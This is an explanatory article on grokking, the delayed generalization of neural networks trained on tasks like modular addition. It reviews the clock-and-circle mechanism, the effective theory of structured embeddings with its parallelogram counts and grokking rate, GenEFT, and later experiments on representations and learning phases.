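# Effective theory and weight-norm explanations of grokking

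## What grokking is and how it is measured

Grokking is when a neural network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the function's answers on a set of examples, the training data, closer to the correct ones. Researchers keep other examples back as test data and use the accuracy on these to check whether the network has learned a rule or only memorized the answers. In most training runs, the two accuracies rise together, or the test accuracy levels off early and stays there. In a run with grokking, the training accuracy reaches 100% while the test accuracy is still close to guessing. Little seems to change for thousands of steps, and then the test accuracy also climbs towards 100%. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, call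 these stages the memorization phase, the plateau and the generalization phase. The delay is the number of steps between reaching high training accuracy and reaching high test accuracy.

### The first experiments

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to complete the tables of binary operations, which are rules that turn two symbols into a third. The networks had two layers and about 400,000 weights, excluding those that represent the input symbols. The operations included addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, several polynomials, and the composition of permutations of five objects (the group S5).

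Modular addition has since become the standard test task. To add two numbers mod p, one adds them as usual and keeps the remainder after division by p, much as a clock does with hours. The table for p = 5 has 25 cells:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 | ? |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | ? | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | ? | 0 | 1 | ? |
| **4** | ? | 0 | ? | 2 | ? |

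Here the 15 filled cells form the training set, a training fraction of 60%, and the question marks form the test set. Anyone who recognizes the rule can fill in the ten missing answers, but it is also possible to memorize the 15 visible ones without learning anything about the rest. The network has less information than the reader because it receives each number as a separate symbol, and nothing in the input indicates that 3 comes after 2.

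Training fractions from different papers are not always comparable. Power and colleagues drew their training sets at random from all equations, so 0 + 2 may be a training example and 2 + 0 a test example, as in the table. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) counts each such pair as one example, which leaves p(p + 1)/2 examples instead of p².

The best-known run of Power and colleagues is on division mod 97, with half of the table as training data. Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. The network showed very little sign of generalization before step 100,000, and its accuracy on the held-out half became near-perfect only close to step 1,000,000. They used the optimizer Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and switched off weight decay, the steady shrinking of the weights that most later experiments rely on. Their aim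 was to show how late generalization can begin.

They measured the effect of the training fraction most closely on the S5 table. When the training set was 25–30% of the data, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%, which compounds to a factor of roughly five to eight over five points. The time needed to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps throughout, so nearly all of the added delay came between fitting the training data and generalizing. With much more data, the training and test curves moved closer together. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y mod 97, the networks did not generalize within the steps allowed at any training fraction up to 95%.

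*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) gives a gentler curve. It covers 384 configurations of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of layers, trained on addition mod 113 and division mod 97. The delay ranged from 100 to more than 100,000 steps. In the fitted formula, the time to generalize falls roughly with the square of the training fraction, so doubling the data cuts it about fourfold, and going from 25% to 30% would shorten it by a factor of only about 1.4. The tasks and networks differ from those of Power and colleagues, but the sampling probably matters too, because Kataria used only four training fractions between 30% and 97%, which leaves out most of the steep region, and fitted the formula only to the 297 runs that generalized. Most configurations had a single random seed, and the formula accounts for 73% of the variance, so it is a rough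 guide for small MLPs.

### Embeddings, losses and weights

A network for these tasks has two parts, a representation and a decoder. The representation is the set of embeddings, which are trainable vectors that each stand for one symbol. The decoder is everything that turns embeddings into an answer. The simplified network in *Towards Understanding Grokking* adds the embeddings of a and b and passes the sum through a decoder, Dec(E_a + E_b). In a transformer, the decoder consists of the attention layers, which combine information from different input positions, and the MLP layers after them. Training changes both parts at once, though not necessarily at the same speed.

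The network outputs a list of scores called logits, one for each possible answer, and its answer is the one with the highest logit. Training uses a finer signal than right or wrong, called the loss. Cross-entropy loss turns the logits z into probabilities by the softmax formula, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j), and takes −log p_c for the correct answer c, averaged over the training examples. It never reaches zero. Suppose there are 113 possible answers and all the wrong ones have equal logits. A lead of 10 for the right answer gives a loss of about 0.005, and a lead of 20 gives about 0.0000002. Accuracy is 100% in both cases, but the loss still falls when the logits grow. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that training therefore keeps increasing the logits after the network has fitted the data. Squared loss is the squared distance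 between the output and a fixed target, so it is zero when the output equals the target and rises again if the output overshoots.

Measuring the delay by accuracy requires a threshold. Power and colleagues used 99% on held-out data, Kataria used 95%, and Liu, Kitouni and colleagues used 90%. The choice makes little difference to the delay when test accuracy jumps, but can change it considerably when accuracy rises slowly. Regression tasks, where the target is a quantity rather than one of a list of answers, also need a tolerance for counting an output as correct. In one such task, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, required an error below 0.01. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, warn that accuracy curves for regression can mislead because of this tolerance, and they track the loss instead.

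The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Some papers plot the squared norm instead. Before training, the experimenter draws random weights of a standard size and multiplies them all by a factor α, called the initialization scale. Setting α = 2 doubles the initial weight norm without changing the direction of the weight vector.

Weight decay pulls the norm down during training. The older way to get this effect is to add a penalty, (λ/2) times the squared weight norm, to the loss L. The gradient of the penalty is λθ, where θ stands for the weights, and one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η becomes

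θ ← θ − η(∇L + λθ) = (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L.

The step multiplies the weights by (1 − ηλ) and moves them downhill on the loss. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that the two forms differ under Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient, including the penalty's share, by a running record of that gradient's size, so weights with large gradients shrink less than others. The paper's variant, AdamW, "decouples" the shrinking from the gradient step by applying it separately. In PyTorch, the most widely used software library for this work, AdamW subtracts ηλθ from the weights before each gradient step, which again multiplies them by (1 − ηλ) (*Source code for torch.optim.adamw*).

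*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) notes that Loshchilov and Hutter's own formula multiplies the weights by (1 − λ) at each step, whereas PyTorch first multiplies λ by the learning rate. Grokking experiments commonly use a decay of 1, which would erase the weights at every step under the original formula, so they must follow the PyTorch convention. With a learning rate of 0.001, the factor is then 0.999 per step, which by itself would halve the weight norm in about 690 steps. With a tenth of that learning rate, halving would take ten times as long, so a weight decay value means little without the learning rate. In practice the norm does not shrink to zero, because the gradient of the loss counteracts the decay once smaller weights start to worsen the fit.

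Power and colleagues found that weight decay was the most effective of the interventions they tried on S5. It more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most of the others.

### What the network has learned after grokking

Researchers know in detail what a network trained on modular addition computes after it has generalized. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition mod 113, using 30% of the 12,769 pairs as training data and AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. The network fitted the training data quickly and generalized after about 10,000 steps. They then analyzed the trained weights to work out the algorithm it had learned.

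The network places the numbers on circles. On a circle of frequency k the number a sits at the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. A sum that passes 113 has gone round by whole turns and lands where the remainder lies, so the wrap-around needs no separate treatment. The embeddings hold the sine and cosine of each angle. Write x for the angle of a and y for the angle of b on one of the circles. The attention and MLP layers combine the sines and cosines by the school identities

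cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y,

and the last layer gives each candidate answer c a logit made of terms cos(w_k(a + b − c)). Every such term is largest when c is the right answer. One circle would hardly do, because the closest wrong answer on it scores 0.998 where the right one scores 1. The network used five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The near misses fall on different numbers for different frequencies, and only the right answer scores high on all five.

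The evidence for this reading is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits. Nanda and colleagues found that deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss markedly, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. There are also other solutions to the same task. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that Zhong and colleagues named this solution the "Clock" in 2023 and found an alternative, the "Pizza". According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), two-layer networks without attention also learn single-frequency features, and the random initialization determines which frequencies they learn.

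Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could look for it in earlier snapshots of the same run. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly while test accuracy stays flat. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies and a constant are kept in the logits, and it falls as the circles become useful. Excluded loss is the training loss after removing the five frequencies, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the circles for answers it had first memorized. The network memorized until about step 1,400 without using the five frequencies. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training and test loss stayed flat. Test loss dropped only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, as the remains of the memorizing solution disappeared and the weight norm fell sharply.

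So the plateau appears only in the usual curves. But the measures cannot predict the jump in a new run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues themselves say that they have no criterion for when the transition will come.

Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization (pressure towards simpler solutions). However, the million-step run of Power and colleagues generalized without weight decay. The two studies used different operations, networks and training lengths, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but an explanation of grokking must account for both.

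### Three questions and four explanations

An explanation of grokking has to answer three questions, which closely follow those Liu, Kitouni and colleagues posed in 2022. Why does the network generalize at all, when memorized answers already fit the training data? Why does it generalize so late? Why does too little data prevent generalization, and why does the delay grow steeply as the training fraction falls towards a critical value? The circles described by Nanda and colleagues show what the network ends up learning on one task, but not why training leads to that solution or what determines how long it takes.

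Four explanations of grokking have drawn most of the discussion. They don't conflict on every point, and Bertolotti and Cazzola conclude from the literature that several mechanisms may operate at different stages of training. The effective theory of *Towards Understanding Grokking*, from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, holds that a network generalizes when its embeddings form a structure that fits the task (parallelograms, for ordinary addition). Generalization is delayed when this structure forms more slowly than the decoder fits the training data. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, from the same group, attribute the delay to weights that start or become too large and must shrink to a "Goldilocks zone" of weight norms where the test loss is low. Varma and colleagues explain grokking by circuit efficiency. They argue that the generalizing solution takes longer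 to learn than the memorizing one but produces larger logits from the same weight norm, so it gradually takes over under weight decay if the training set is large enough. Kumar and colleagues argue that the network first fits the training data with features that stay close to their initial state (lazy training), and generalizes only when the features later change to suit the task (rich training).

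## The effective theory of structured embeddings

In physics, an effective theory describes a complicated system by the few quantities that matter at the scale of interest. For example, engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe from the water's density, viscosity and pressure without following single molecules. Liu and colleagues treat a network the same way. Although training may change every weight, their theory leaves out the decoder and follows only the embeddings, and it replaces the real training loss with a simpler function of where these vectors lie. The theory can explain why a network generalizes at all and why it needs a minimum amount of data. The delay before generalization also depends on how fast the decoder learns, which the theory does not describe.

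### Parallelograms

The theory concerns a toy model that learns ordinary, non-modular addition of the numbers 0 to p − 1. The model outputs Dec(E_a + E_b), where E_a and E_b are the embeddings of the two inputs and Dec is an MLP decoder. The architecture adds the embeddings, so the network does not have to learn this step. In the regression version, the target for each possible answer c is a fixed random vector Y_c. The targets for 7 and 8 are no more alike than those for 7 and 15, so they contain no information about the order of the numbers.

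Suppose that the training set contains 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9. If E₅ + E₉ equals E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same input for both sums and returns 14 for both, so the network gets 5 + 9 right without training on it. Four such embeddings form the corners of a parallelogram, and Liu and colleagues call (i, j, m, n) a parallelogram whenever E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n, up to a small tolerance. They prove two propositions.

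By Proposition 1, every parallelogram satisfies i + j = m + n when the training loss is zero. If the two sums differed, the decoder would still receive the same input for both pairs and return the same output. Zero loss would require that output to equal both Y_{i+j} and Y_{m+n}, but two independently drawn random vectors are almost surely different. The proof relies on zero loss for both pairs, so strictly it covers only parallelograms whose two pairs are in the training set.

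Conversely, Proposition 2 shows that if the training loss is zero and the decoder is injective, meaning that it never maps two different inputs to the same output, then for any (i, j) and (m, n) in the training set with i + j = m + n, the four embeddings must form a parallelogram. Zero loss gives Dec(E_i + E_j) = Y_{i+j} = Y_{m+n} = Dec(E_m + E_n), and injectivity then gives E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n. Injectivity forces this structure on the embeddings, but it is a strong assumption. An ordinary classifier assigns a whole region of inputs to one answer, so it can be correct on both pairs without the two sums being exactly equal.

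Known parallelograms imply new ones. Adding E₀ + E₄ = E₁ + E₃ to E₁ + E₅ = E₂ + E₄ and cancelling gives E₀ + E₅ = E₂ + E₃, so a network trained on 0 + 5 can also answer 2 + 3. With enough independent equations, the embeddings must be equally spaced along a line, E_k = a + kb for two fixed vectors a and b. For p = 6, Liu and colleagues count eight training pairs out of 21 as sufficient, but their list contains (2, 4) twice, so seven are enough.

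The representation quality index (RQI) measures structure as the number of true parallelograms found in the embeddings divided by the number possible for that p. A perfect line has an RQI of 1, and random embeddings have an RQI near 0. The parallelograms also determine a predicted accuracy, which is the fraction of pairs in the whole table that count as correct. A pair counts as correct if it is in the training set or forms a parallelogram with a training pair of the same sum.

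A perfect line does not guarantee perfect accuracy, because the decoder also needs at least one training example for each answer. The seven pairs in the p = 6 example determine the line completely, but their sums are only 2, 4 and 6, so the decoder never learns which output belongs to an odd sum. For p = 10, by a simple count, training on a random 40% of the pairs would leave the decoder without an example of the answer for about a fifth of the table on average, even with perfectly placed embeddings. RQI therefore measures only structure, which matters for the critical training fraction below.

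### From the training loss to the effective loss

Liu and colleagues motivate the effective loss with a linear decoder, Dec(r) = Ar + b, where r is the sum of two embeddings. With squared loss and an embedding learning rate η_x, gradient descent moves r according to

dr/dt = −η_x Aᵀ(Ar + b − y),

where y is the target. Another sum r′ with the same target obeys the same equation. Subtracting one from the other removes both b and y:

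d(r − r′)/dt = −η_x AᵀA(r − r′).

Two sums with the same answer therefore pull each other together with a force proportional to their distance, as if a spring joined them. Which answer they share makes no difference. To remove the decoder from the equation, the authors take the limit in which it learns infinitely slowly, so that A keeps its initial value, and they use the fact that AᵀA is close to the identity matrix under standard initialization. Averaging the energy of the springs over all parallelograms that the training set D implies, a set they write as P₀(D), gives, up to a constant factor,

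ℓ₀ = (1/|P₀(D)|) Σ |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|².

Shrinking all embeddings to zero would minimize ℓ₀ without creating any structure. They prevent this by dividing by the overall size of the embeddings, and the effective loss is

ℓ_eff = ℓ₀/Z₀, with Z₀ = Σ |E_k|².

The division is a choice and does not follow from the linear decoder. The slow-decoder limit is harder to accept. The theory's explanation of the delay requires a decoder that learns fast compared with the embeddings, so the effective loss is best justified where grokking is least likely.

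Gradient descent on ℓ_eff gives

dE_k/dt = −(1/Z₀) ∂ℓ₀/∂E_k + (2ℓ₀/Z₀²) E_k.

Two quantities are supposed to stay constant under this equation. For Z₀, we take the dot product of both sides with 2E_k and sum over k, which gives dZ₀/dt on the left. Since ℓ₀ is quadratic in the embeddings, Σ E_k · ∂ℓ₀/∂E_k = 2ℓ₀, and the right-hand side becomes −4ℓ₀/Z₀ + 4ℓ₀/Z₀ = 0. Z₀, the overall size of the embeddings, therefore stays constant, so the embeddings cannot collapse.

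The other quantity is the sum of the embeddings, C = Σ E_k. Every spring pulls two embeddings one way and two the other way, so the derivatives of ℓ₀ add up to zero, and only the last term of the equation is left, giving dC/dt = (2ℓ₀/Z₀²)C. The sum is therefore constant only if it starts at zero, with the embeddings centred on the origin. Otherwise it grows, because moving all the embeddings away from the origin together increases Z₀ and lowers ℓ_eff without adding any structure. Liu and colleagues' proof omits the last term, but this mistake matters little because the theory is about normalized embeddings with their mean subtracted.

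### How fast the line forms

Each coordinate of the embeddings obeys the same equations, so it is enough to study one-dimensional embeddings. Let R be the list (E₀, …, E_{p−1}) and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ₀, divided by Z₀. Liu and colleagues then write

dR/dt = −HR, with the solution R(t) = Σ a_i v_i exp(−λ_i t).

The eigenvectors v_i of H are patterns of displacement that keep their shape as they shrink, each at a rate given by its eigenvalue λ_i. This linear equation leaves out the term (2ℓ₀/Z₀²)R, which multiplies all embeddings by the same factor. The omission changes the overall scale but not the ratios between the patterns, so it doesn't affect how fast the line emerges.

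Two eigenvalues are always zero because neither shifting all embeddings together nor stretching an evenly spaced line breaks a parallelogram. Every other pattern is a distortion that has to fade, and the slowest one determines how long this takes. Its rate is λ₃, the smallest eigenvalue after the two zeros, which is called the grokking rate. This distortion shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) in a time 1/λ₃, or 1/(λ₃η) steps with learning rate η. If λ₃ is also zero, some distortion never fades, and the training set does not contain enough information to determine the line.

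The case p = 4 is small enough to calculate by hand, with ten pairs and only three true parallelograms. Liu and colleagues list the three equations but not their rates, so the eigenvalues in the table come from a separate calculation based on their definitions.

| Training pairs | Equations | Eigenvalues of H, times Z₀ | λ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2), (1,1) | E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁ | 0, 0, 0, 12 | 0 |
| the same, with (1,3), (2,2) | also E₁ + E₃ = 2E₂ | 0, 0, 2, 10 | 2/Z₀ |
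| the same, with (0,3), (1,2) | also E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂ | 0, 0, 4, 20/3 | 4/Z₀ |

With only (0,2) and (1,1), the equation puts E₁ halfway between E₀ and E₂ but lets E₃ lie anywhere. Four unknowns and one equation leave three free dimensions, one more than a line has. Adding (1,3) and (2,2) fixes E₃ in terms of E₁ and E₂, so the line is the only solution.

To find the rates, we can write the equations as the vectors u = (1, −2, 1, 0) and w = (0, 1, −2, 1). With two parallelograms in the average, Z₀H = uuᵀ + wwᵀ. Both vectors have squared length 6 and their dot product is −4, so the nonzero eigenvalues are 6 − 4 = 2 and 6 + 4 = 10. The slow pattern, with eigenvalue 2, is u + w = (1, −1, −1, 1), in which the two outer numbers move one way and the two inner numbers move the other. The fast pattern, with eigenvalue 10, is u − w = (1, −3, 3, −1), whose signs alternate.

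The last two pairs, (0,3) and (1,2), contribute an equation whose vector is u + w. It follows from the other two equations, so it puts no new constraint on the embeddings, but it acts on the slow pattern but not on the zigzag. Averaging over three parallelograms now gives eigenvalues of ⅔ × (2 + 4) = 4 and ⅔ × 10 = 20/3. The rate λ₃ doubles, so the line forms in half the time. With embeddings of unit variance (Z₀ = 4) and a learning rate of 0.001, the slowest distortion shrinks by a factor of e in about 1,000 steps instead of 2,000.

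According to the theory, more data can help in two ways. Below the critical amount, they supply missing equations. Above it, they mostly supply redundant ones, which speed up the formation of a line that the other data already determine. More data may not always help, because ℓ₀ is an average, and adding an equation that does not involve the slow pattern reduces the weight of those that do.

### Tests of the theory

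Liu and colleagues ran most of their tests with p = 10, which gives 55 pairs, and with one-dimensional embeddings. They first compared the accuracy predicted from the parallelograms with the trained networks' accuracy on the whole table, across many training fractions and random seeds. The two agreed closely, so in this setting the networks got unseen sums right almost only when the answers could be inferred from parallelograms.

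The test of the critical training fraction is more demanding, because the prediction requires no training and has no adjustable constants. To make it, one draws a random training set, lists the equations it implies and checks whether they determine a unique line. The probability that they do rises sharply near a training fraction of 0.4. In trained networks, the median number of steps needed to reach an RQI of 0.95 also changed abruptly near 0.4. This is the theory's best result, but it concerns the structure of the embeddings. By the count above, a network at that fraction could not yet be right on the full table. Varma and colleagues also derive a critical amount of data, but from the efficiency of competing solutions, so the existence of a threshold does not by itself favour either account.

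The theory predicted speed less accurately. In the theory, λ₃ is almost always zero below a training fraction of 0.4 and increases on average above it, so the predicted number of steps falls as the training set grows. The measured number also fell, but the values did not match, and Liu and colleagues claim only qualitative agreement. They also compared the paths that ten embeddings took in the theory and in a trained network, and again the agreement was only qualitative. Both sets of embeddings settled into an evenly spaced line after about 3/(λ₃η) steps, but they took different paths. Liu and colleagues suggest that the paths may differ because the theory leaves out the decoder.

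Other results of theirs also point to the decoder. Trained networks usually formed fewer parallelograms than their training sets implied, even with settings chosen to favour structure. For p = 4, they trained networks on the six pairs in the last row of the table, which imply the full line. The networks formed more parallelograms when the embeddings had a learning rate of 0.01 and the decoder 0.001 than when the two rates were swapped. The effective loss is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain this difference.

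Liu and colleagues extended the theory beyond addition to S₃, the six permutations of three objects, where the order of the two inputs matters. They replaced the embedding vectors with 3 × 3 matrices and hard-coded matrix multiplication in place of addition, so the output became Dec(E_a E_b). A generalized parallelogram is then a set of four matrices with E_a E_b = E_c E_d. For addition, two parallelograms can imply a third, but without commutativity it takes three to imply a fourth. Taking the best random seed at each training fraction, they found a critical fraction of about 0.5. The predicted accuracy was only a lower bound on this task, since networks were often right on more pairs than their parallelograms could account for, and they concluded that some other mechanism must also contribute.

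They also trained a transformer with 256-dimensional embeddings on addition modulo 53. Its embeddings showed no visible pattern in their first two principal components (the directions in which they vary most) while the network was only memorizing, but formed a circle when it generalized. At the end of training, a few principal components were enough for 99% accuracy. Projecting the initial random embeddings onto these final directions already showed part of the circle. Training seems to have selected and cleaned up a pattern that was partly present by chance. These observations are consistent with the idea that structured embeddings lead to generalization, but they do not test the effective loss or λ₃.

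### Why modular addition needs more

Liu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested the predictions only in one dimension with hard-coded addition. In high dimensions, RQI is too strict. The embeddings may form a line in one direction and be random in all others, which gives an RQI near 0 even though a decoder could ignore the random directions and generalize. The theory also doesn't model how the decoder changes during training. Finally, it uses the straight-line distance between two sums, although what matters is whether the decoder distinguishes between them.

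The last point implies that the ideal network of Proposition 2 does not exist for modular addition. Suppose that E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n whenever i + j and m + n leave the same remainder mod p. Then E_{i+1} + E₀ = E_i + E₁ for every i, so consecutive embeddings always differ by the same vector, E₁ − E₀. After p steps we are back at the starting embedding, which means this vector is zero and all embeddings coincide. A network with identical embeddings cannot distinguish the numbers, so no injective decoder can fit the full modular table. The paper does not draw this conclusion, and one of its appendices argues that the toy setting covers all commutative groups, including modular addition.

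The circle works because the decoder is not injective. For two points on a circle, E_a + E_b lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the remainder of a + b, while its distance from the centre depends on the difference between a and b. A decoder that uses only the direction gets the answer right. Liu and colleagues describe such a decoder as one that cuts the plane into pizza slices. They suggest redefining parallelograms by the distances that affect the decoder's output, but do not develop this into equations.

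In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) wrote down forces that do produce circles. He trained a small network on addition modulo 17 with two-dimensional embeddings and the same hard-coded sum. Its embeddings settled into circles or grids, and the grids often had imperfections. Across four weight decay settings with 100 runs each, circles averaged 60–77% validation accuracy, compared with 18–52% for all other arrangements. Among those other arrangements, accuracy fell as imperfections increased, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.92.

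Muşat then replaced the network with 17 particles that move under three forces. Pairs with the same modular sum attract each other, as in the effective theory. Pairs with different sums repel each other, more strongly at short distances. An alignment force pushes pairs with the same sum towards a common direction from the origin. Muşat attributes this force to weight decay, which keeps the decoder's weights small and leaves mainly their direction free. The particles formed the same circles and grids as the trained embeddings. Out of 100 simulations, none produced a circle when the alignment force was 0.5, 17 did at 1.0, and 56 did at 2.0. The force formulas are well-motivated guesses, not derived from the loss, so the simulation shows that such forces are sufficient to produce these structures but not that they produce them in the trained network. A central question in *Beyond Neural Collapse*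 (2026) is still why a network trained only on class labels should find the circular arrangement.

### Putting the decoder back

Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024), two of them from the original group, returned to the missing decoder in *GenEFT*, an effective theory for networks that learn relations between objects. Given two of 30 objects, the network predicts whether a relation such as "greater than" or "equal modulo 3" holds between them. The embeddings are two-dimensional by default, and the decoder receives them side by side, so the network has to learn how to combine them. This setup removes the hard-coded operation and the restriction to one dimension.

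The new equations follow two embeddings that belong to the same class and lie close together. Let c be their separation and a the sensitivity of the decoder to that separation, both in suitable units. With learning rates η_x for the embeddings and η_A for the decoder,

da/dt = −2η_A c² a, dc/dt = −η_x a² c.

The embeddings approach each other as long as the decoder is sensitive to the difference between them, and the decoder loses this sensitivity as long as they are apart. Either change reduces the training loss. The quantity a²/(2η_A) − c²/η_x stays constant, as differentiating it shows, and its sign determines the outcome. If it is positive, c goes to zero and the embeddings merge, which Baek and colleagues identify with generalization. If it is negative, a goes to zero first, so the decoder's output no longer depends on the difference and the embeddings stop moving. The network has then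 fitted the pair without learning that the two objects are alike, which the authors identify with memorization.

For normally distributed starting values with spreads σ_a and σ_c, the probability that the embeddings merge is

(2/π) arctan[(σ_a/σ_c) √(η_x/(2η_A))].

With equal spreads, this is 39% when the two learning rates are equal and 73% when the embeddings learn ten times faster than the decoder. It quantifies the competition that the 2022 theory described only in words.

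The experiments do not confirm the formula as written. The formula contains the ratio of the two learning rates, so on logarithmic axes the boundary between generalization and memorization should be a straight line with slope +1. Baek and colleagues instead state that the formula predicts a slope of −1, and they report observing that slope, which contradicts the theory if the report is correct. They conclude as a rule of thumb that the product of the two rates must stay below about 10⁻⁷. Under that rule, a higher embedding learning rate makes generalization less likely, whereas the formula implies the opposite.

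*When Representations Align* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2024) gives the work independent support of another kind. It derives an effective theory for two nearby data points in any network flexible enough for its encoder (the part before the hidden representation) and decoder to behave like arbitrary smooth functions. The theory reduces all details of the architecture to two effective learning rates, which have to be fitted. With these fitted, it matched the training of deep networks with several architectures and activation functions on two data points. When both points have the same target, its formula for the final separation reduces to the condition in *GenEFT*, apart from a constant factor. The theory fails when the initial weights are very large, because the two representations then start far apart and the linear approximation on which both theories depend no longer holds. This is a serious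 gap, since grokking experiments often use large initial weights on purpose.

*GenEFT* also replaces the counting of parallelograms with a more general estimate of how much data a network needs. If it takes b bits to single out one relation from its class, and each yes-or-no example supplies at most one bit, then at least b examples are necessary. Because random examples repeat information, the authors estimate the training fraction needed to infer a share α of the bits as

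p_c = (1/N) · log(1 − α)/log(1 − 1/b),

where N is the number of all pairs. For equality modulo 3 on 30 objects, b is about 48 and N is 900. The strict minimum is then 5% of the pairs, and inferring 90% of the bits takes about 12%. Trained networks followed the predicted curves roughly but needed more data. Baek and colleagues attribute part of the excess to an "inductive gap", the data a network uses up in learning general properties of the relation, such as symmetry. The gap was smallest when they built these properties into the decoder, for example by giving it only the squared difference of the two embeddings. That result also shows how much the hard-coded addition of 2022 may have helped the toy model.

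The equations for a and c determine whether two embeddings merge, and the estimate of p_c determines how much data is necessary, but neither predicts the number of steps between fitting and generalizing in a full network. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) addresses timing directly, but only for networks made of linear layers. It defines a classifier clock, the time until the training loss falls below a chosen level, and a representation clock, the time until the representation is within a chosen distance of its simple final form. Its central claim is that grokking can occur when the classifier clock grows with the logarithm of the target accuracy while the representation clock grows as a power of the target precision. On this account, the gap between the two times widens as the task requires a more precise structure. In the 2022 theory, by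 contrast, distortions of the line shrink exponentially, so the time needed is also logarithmic in the precision.

### Evidence from larger networks

The idea that representations learn slowly and the decoder learns fast has held up better than the specific equations. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, trained MLPs and transformers on addition mod 113, the composition of permutations of five objects, and sparse parity, where the answer depends on three unknown positions out of 40. They split each network before its last layer and measured the smallest number of random dimensions of the hidden representation that keeps the classes separable. They also trained a new last layer on the same representation and training data, and compared its accuracy with that of the original last layer.

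They found that the representation improved gradually, including during the plateau, while the network's last layer was biased towards the training examples until generalization began. Their measures do not require a particular geometry and work in high dimensions, so they partly provide the index that Liu and colleagues wanted in place of RQI. But their representation includes most of what would be the decoder in the toy model. The result therefore supports the idea that parts of the network learn at different speeds, without showing that the difference lies at the input embeddings.

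Experiments that manipulate the embeddings bear more directly on the theory. They show that the delay between memorization and generalization disappears when the embeddings supply structure that fits the task. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) compares four ways of encoding the inputs of a feed-forward network that learns addition mod 113. With Fourier embeddings, which already contain the sines and cosines of the angles the task requires, the network memorized and generalized at the same time. With one-hot embeddings, which carry no information about the numbers, it grokked in the usual way. It also grokked with embeddings taken from a GPT language model, so general knowledge about numbers was not enough to remove the delay. Binary embeddings led to steady improvement on modular addition but did not remove the sharp transition on modular multiplication.

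*Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports the converse experiment, in which freezing the embedding layer at its random initial values suppressed grokking on modular addition. Together these results are good evidence that a suitable representation has to form before the network generalizes. They do not show that it must form in the embedding layer, since a network with one-hot inputs can build it in its first layer of weights.

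Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, dispute the order of events. They measured how far a network's predictions violate the symmetries of its task, such as a + b = b + a and (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). The network first memorized the training data, then its violations declined, and then its embeddings reorganized into a visible shape. Test accuracy became perfect in the second stage, and the shape mostly appeared afterwards. In 20 runs per task, a threshold in the violation measure separated the runs that generalized from those that did not. Penalizing violations also sped up generalization, and did so more than penalties that favour low-dimensional embeddings.

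If the geometry comes last, it cannot be what makes the network generalize, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A network that confidently gives correct answers everywhere satisfies the symmetries automatically, so symmetry violations must disappear along with test errors. The penalty may also supply information missing from the training set, because when only one of a + b and b + a is a training example, forcing them to agree reveals the answer to the other.

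The order also depends on how one looks for structure. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* uses the similarity between all pairs of embeddings and reports patterns visible before the main rise in test accuracy. Hwang and Park look mainly at leading principal components and note that the shape becomes visible there only once the embeddings have collapsed to a few dimensions. Nanda and colleagues, who knew which frequencies to look for, found the circles developing throughout the plateau. Useful structure therefore probably forms before generalization and only later becomes easy to see in the leading components. Symmetry still gives a reason for the embeddings to end up on a circle rather than in some other compact arrangement, which the effective theory does not do in the modular case.

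## The four learning phases and their diagrams

The effective loss leaves out the decoder, so it cannot show when a network will fit its training data long before its embeddings form a structure. To study this, Liu and colleagues trained the toy model many times while varying two hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate), labelled each combination by its outcome, and plotted the labels on a grid. They call the outcomes learning phases and the plots phase diagrams, after the charts that show the temperatures and pressures at which water is solid, liquid or vapour.

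### Four outcomes

| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Test accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

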